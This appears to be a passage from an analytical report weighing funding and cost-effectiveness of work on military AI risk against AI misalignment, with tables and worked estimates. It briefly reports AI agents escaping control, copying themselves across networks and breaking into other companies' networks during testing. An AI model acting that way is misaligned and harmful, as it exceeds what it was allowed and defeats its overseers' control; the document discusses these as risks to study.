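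These sources disagree less than their lists suggest. Ord and 80,000 Hours care most about humanity's long-term future, and both rank misaligned AI first. The Global Challenges Foundation and the Bulletin write for governments and the public about existing dangers.

### Money and staff

The available figures for funding and staff measure different things. For AI safety, the funding figure comes from a table of funders kept by Manifund, a website that channels donations to projects, and the staff count comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. The nuclear funding figure is from the Peace and Security Funding Map, as quoted in a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The estimate for great-power war is from 80,000 Hours.

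| Field | Money | Staff | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About $570 million in 2025; $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | 1,100 in 2025 | Grants from 13 funders; 600 technical and 500 other full-time workers |
| Nuclear risk | $27 million in 2021 | – | Private grants only |
| Great-power war | – | 13,000 | A guessed share of US officials and researchers |
| Military AI risk | No known total | No known total | – |

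The AI total is the sum of Manifund's entries. It counts some money twice, because some funders give to others on the list, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Most of the growth comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion this year, including $352 million in August. Its 2025 figure covers technical safety, security and the training of new researchers. Manifund lists $409 million for Coefficient Giving that year, presumably because it counts other work too.

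Private funding for nuclear issues, by contrast, fell from $84 million in 2018 to $27 million in 2021. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest donors, gave $100 million between 2015 and 2020 and then a last $30 million over three years, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected its departure to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after new donors had filled the rest. But governments spend billions on nuclear security, so losing every private grant would barely change total spending. A fall in donations makes the field more neglected only for work that governments won't fund, such as independent criticism of their own plans.

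Nobody seems to have added up the funding for work on military AI risk, but individual grants give a rough idea. Founders Pledge gave $1.86 million to start a research institute at the University of California. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* calls the institute one of the few non-governmental organisations that focus explicitly on risks from advanced military technology. According to the *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*, Founders Pledge's catastrophic risk fund gave less than that, $1.67 million, to all ten of its grantees in 2025. Those grantees also worked on nuclear, biological and general AI risks.

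The estimate that 13,000 people work on the risk of great-power war is mostly guesswork. It assumes that 250,000 US government employees work on related issues and spend 5 percent of their effort on the relevant dangers, equivalent to 12,500 people, and it adds 5 percent of 10,000 researchers, or 500. If the share were 1 percent, the total would be 2,600. When 80,000 Hours compared the 13,000 with an old count of 400 people working on existential risk from AI, war appeared to have over 30 times as many people working on it. With McAleese's count of 1,100, the ratio falls to about 12.

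AI safety is therefore the more neglected field by number of people but the less neglected by private money. Neither comparison is much help in judging how neglected military AI is, because most of the 13,000 presumably don't work on it. For example, a diplomat who specialises in trade with China may help to prevent a war without ever considering how chatbots affect intelligence reports.

### The case for a low rank

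War could cause human extinction in only a few ways. 80,000 Hours considered five: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, conventional war, AI, and weapons not yet invented. It put the risk of extinction from each at about 0.005 percent this century, for a total of about 0.025 percent. AI used by armed forces could account for only part of that. A statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller implies a much higher risk, with any given war having at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. At that rate, 50 wars in a century would carry a risk of 1.5 percent. 80,000 Hours thinks this is too high because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than the Second World War.

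Large institutions already exist to prevent war, and most governments and citizens have strong reasons to want them to succeed. This makes it harder for a newcomer to find something useful that nobody has tried. The argument is stronger for diplomacy in general than for military AI, because a foreign ministry with thousands of staff may have nobody who understands how a language model fails.

Even an influential official may not know which policy would help. Researchers disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade makes countries more peaceful. Nuclear arsenals may have made great-power wars rarer while making smaller conflicts more common, and it is hard to tell which effect matters more.

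80,000 Hours guessed that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least 10 times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as an engineered pandemic, by the same amount. Less conflict would reduce the risk from all five routes at once, which offsets about a factor of five of that difficulty. A person would therefore need to be at least two or three times better suited to reducing conflict for it to be the better choice. 80,000 Hours warns that this calculation is very rough. The calculation also concerns tension between great powers as a whole, and the 80,000 Hours profile describes making nuclear weapons and military AI systems safer as promising.

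### The case for a high rank

Military AI is already in use, so its dangers don't depend on a forecast of superintelligence. The Global Challenges Foundation adds that time to set effective rules is running out, because armed forces struggle to give up a system once their institutions are built around it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude partly supports this claim, since the department changed suppliers but kept using AI for the same work. If the Foundation is right, a grant this year could do more than the same grant in ten years, even if the risk grows in the meantime.

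The evidence of present danger is weaker for catastrophes than for smaller harms. The Founders Pledge review cites a forecast on the website Metaculus that gives a 75 percent chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That threshold is 20,000 times lower than a million deaths. Founders Pledge had also cited an earlier forecast about whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, which resolved as "no".

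A better reason for a high rank is that few people study the strategic risks. According to Founders Pledge, the few specialists in topics such as automation bias and nuclear stability receive even less money than the humanitarian campaigns. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also describes the effects of AI on military decisions and the norms of warfare as understudied. The small grants suggest that this is true, although researchers often say it of their own subject.

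The case also applies to autonomous weapons that work well. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) optimistically assumes that they will kill no more civilians than conventional weapons do, but still finds them dangerous because of their indirect effects. Replacing soldiers with machines might save soldiers' lives, but Aguirre argues in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that a higher chance of nuclear war would far outweigh that benefit.

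Aguirre was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He had the impression that some of them doubted the importance of autonomous weapons, although he had never seen their case in writing. The arguments for ranking war low among catastrophic risks provide most of that case, but they leave open how much a few million dollars could achieve in such a small field.

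### The charge that everyone overlooks catastrophic cyberwar

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University argued in 2025 that AI safety researchers and military ethicists had both overlooked the danger of a state losing control of an AI agent built to plan and carry out cyberattacks on its own. They wrote that safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely and usually assume a superintelligence, while ethicists concentrate on physical weapons and on who is to blame when a machine kills.

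Dubber and Lazar think cyberspace is different from physical warfare because software doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition. A single drone that escapes control soon runs out of supplies, so it is more like an industrial accident, but a software agent can copy itself to other computers and keep running. States also have reasons to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because a threat to civilian life can deter an enemy. A small country without nuclear weapons might even want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack kills its leaders.

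To show that this is feasible, they went through the seven stages of a cyberattack, from gathering information about the target to carrying out the final mission. They found AI tools that could already do the first six nearly or completely on their own. The tools were weakest at the last stage, and they knew of no fully autonomous agent of this kind in use.

AI safety researchers can fairly answer part of the charge. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that Hendrycks and Bengio, each writing with colleagues, had identified cyberattacks as a way for AI to cause harm, and that other researchers had covered AI in nuclear command and biological weapons. The charge has also become less accurate over time. In 2026, as Biddle recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software had broken into other companies' networks during internal testing, and escaped agents became a subject of public alarm.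 The charge is stronger on military agents. Even Aguirre, who wanted autonomous weapons ranked higher, set cyberweapons aside as an important but distinct issue.

It is harder to say whether such an attack could kill millions of people. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe broadly, and their example at the lower end is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. That is less than a quarter of the lowest threshold in use for a global catastrophe. Past attacks have been mild by comparison. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

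An agent that kept attacking power grids in several countries during repairs would be much worse. Cities would lose clean water and hospitals would close if the electricity were out for weeks. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual backups for this reason, along with research into defensive AI and steps to keep the agents out of criminals' hands. Backups would also be worth having against storms and ordinary hackers. The scenario deserves more study than it gets, but the evidence doesn't yet support ranking it beside nuclear war.

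### The charge that rogue AI crowds out a real near miss

The Intercept published Biddle's article about the Chinese ship on 28 September, ten days after CNN revealed the incident. That month, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A former colleague, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of that outcome above 10 percent. Politicians proposed emergency "kill switches" and a halt to AI development. Biddle objected that the scenarios behind these warnings remained vague, and that few people were asking what the Pentagon might do with the same technology under human supervision.

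Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in The Guardian that policymakers pay too much attention to hypothetical superintelligence and too little to unreliable AI in high-stakes settings, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026).

This seems a justified complaint about the news in September, but a less convincing explanation of where money goes. Donations for nuclear work had already fallen by two-thirds by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and MacArthur said it left because a programme it had always meant to be temporary had ended. Donors to AI safety don't appear to have taken their money from nuclear risk.

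The evidence of crowding out is better in research. Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has concentrated on the transition to advanced AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems. It admits its views on other problems may become outdated. War between great powers is partly related to AI, but the profile's comparison with 400 AI researchers shows how old some of the underlying work is.

People who worry about rogue AI can also reply that the two concerns support each other. An analyst's false report and an agent's escape from a test are both reasons not to give armed forces systems that nobody can test properly. Requiring analysts to check original sources would take little effort and wouldn't take researchers away from alignment work. Biddle's objection about vague scenarios applies equally to the claim that the ship incident could have ended humanity.

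A near miss is evidence about how likely a danger is, but it doesn't show that the danger is larger than one that has had no near misses. To judge which is larger, a funder has to compare the two directly.

### What $10 million might achieve

This example compares spending $10 million on military AI risk with spending it on misalignment risk, using invented figures for the effect of the money. The military AI risk is the worked estimate that AI adds 1.18 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war over 25 years. The misalignment risk is set at 5 percentage points, matching the 2022 experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2050. The $10 million would cut the military risk by 0.1 percent of its size or the misalignment risk by 0.02 percent of its size, assuming money goes further in the smaller field.

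| | Military AI | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 1.18 points | 5 points |
| Cut from $10 million | 0.1% of the risk | 0.02% of the risk |
| Catastrophe averted | 0.00118 points (1 in 85,000) | 0.001 points (1 in 100,000) |
| Share ending in extinction | 1% | 50% |
| Extinction averted | 0.0000118 points (1 in 8.5 million) | 0.0005 points (1 in 200,000) |

The two grants avert similar amounts of catastrophic risk, with the military AI grant averting 18 percent more. But the misalignment grant averts about 42 times as much extinction risk. An easy mistake is to subtract 0.1 percentage points from the military risk instead of 0.1 percent of it, which would overstate the benefit by a factor of 85.

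The factor of 42 matters even to people who don't care about future generations, because extinction would kill everyone alive today. Suppose that catastrophes short of extinction kill 300 million people on average, whatever their cause, and that the world has 8 billion people. The military grant then prevents about 4,400 expected deaths and the misalignment grant about 41,500, roughly nine times as many. The two grants would prevent the same number of expected deaths if the average nuclear catastrophe killed about 3.5 billion people, which would require a severe nuclear winter.

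On the same figures, the military grant would cost about $2,200 per life saved, compared with the $3,000 that 80,000 Hours quotes for charities that save children's lives in poor countries. If the grant cut the risk by only 0.05 percent, the charities would save more lives per dollar, and with far more certainty.

### Which inputs reverse the result

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the value at which the two grants would be equally good.

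| Input | In the example | Equal on catastrophe at | Equal on extinction at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI risk | 1.18 points | 1.0 point | 50 points |
| Misalignment risk | 5 points | 5.9 points | 0.12 points |
| Cut in military AI risk | 0.1% | 0.085% | 4.2% |
| Cut in misalignment risk | 0.02% | 0.024% | 0.0005% |
| Military catastrophes ending in extinction | 1% | – | 42% |
| Misalignment catastrophes ending in extinction | 50% | – | 1.2% |

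The result for catastrophe depends heavily on the assumed risks. If AI raises the chance of nuclear war by a tenth instead of a quarter, the military risk falls to about 0.5 points and misalignment work averts twice as much catastrophe as military work. If the misalignment risk is 1 point, military work averts six times as much as misalignment work.

Several moderate changes to the inputs can together reverse the result for extinction, though no small change to a single input does. The example assumes that 50 percent of misalignment catastrophes end in extinction, which is higher than forecasters' medians imply. If the misalignment risk is 1 percentage point, and 20 percent of misalignment catastrophes and 2 percent of nuclear ones end in extinction, misalignment work is only 1.7 times as good as military work. Raising the nuclear share to 7 percent, as the 2022 experts' medians imply for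 the very largest wars, makes military work twice as good as misalignment work.

Rivalry could matter more than any of these. Military competition may push states to build powerful AI carelessly, and the example leaves this out. If rivalry causes a tenth of the misalignment risk, and the military grant also cuts that part by 0.1 percent, misalignment work goes from 42 times as good to about twice as good. If rivalry causes a fifth, the military grant comes out slightly ahead. But if easing rivalry is also 10 times harder, as 80,000 Hours guessed for conflict in general, misalignment work is about eight times as good. Only some military grants could ease rivalry. Talks that made both governments less afraid of losing a race might, but a better test for radar software would not.

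Neglectedness could also change the result. 80,000 Hours sometimes assumes that each doubling of a field's funding achieves about as much as the last. If donors spend $20 million a year on military AI risk, which is only a guess, another $10 million would be more than half a doubling. The same amount added to the $1.85 billion for AI safety would be less than a hundredth of a doubling. If a doubling cut both risks by the same proportion, the proportional cut from the military grant would be 75 times that from the misalignment grant, instead of five times, and misalignment work's advantage in reducing extinction risk would shrink from 42 times to about three. But $10 million might be more than a small field could spend well, especially if it lacks trained people.

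The circumstances of a particular person or funder may matter more than a problem's overall rank. 80,000 Hours advises people to consider their skills and opportunities as well as the ranking, and notes that a group can do better by spreading out as the best openings in one field fill up. A former submarine officer with friends in the Chinese navy would probably accomplish more on military AI than in an alignment laboratory. A donor with $1 million could pay for several workshops on nuclear warning systems, but would add about 0.05 percent to this year's AI safety funding.
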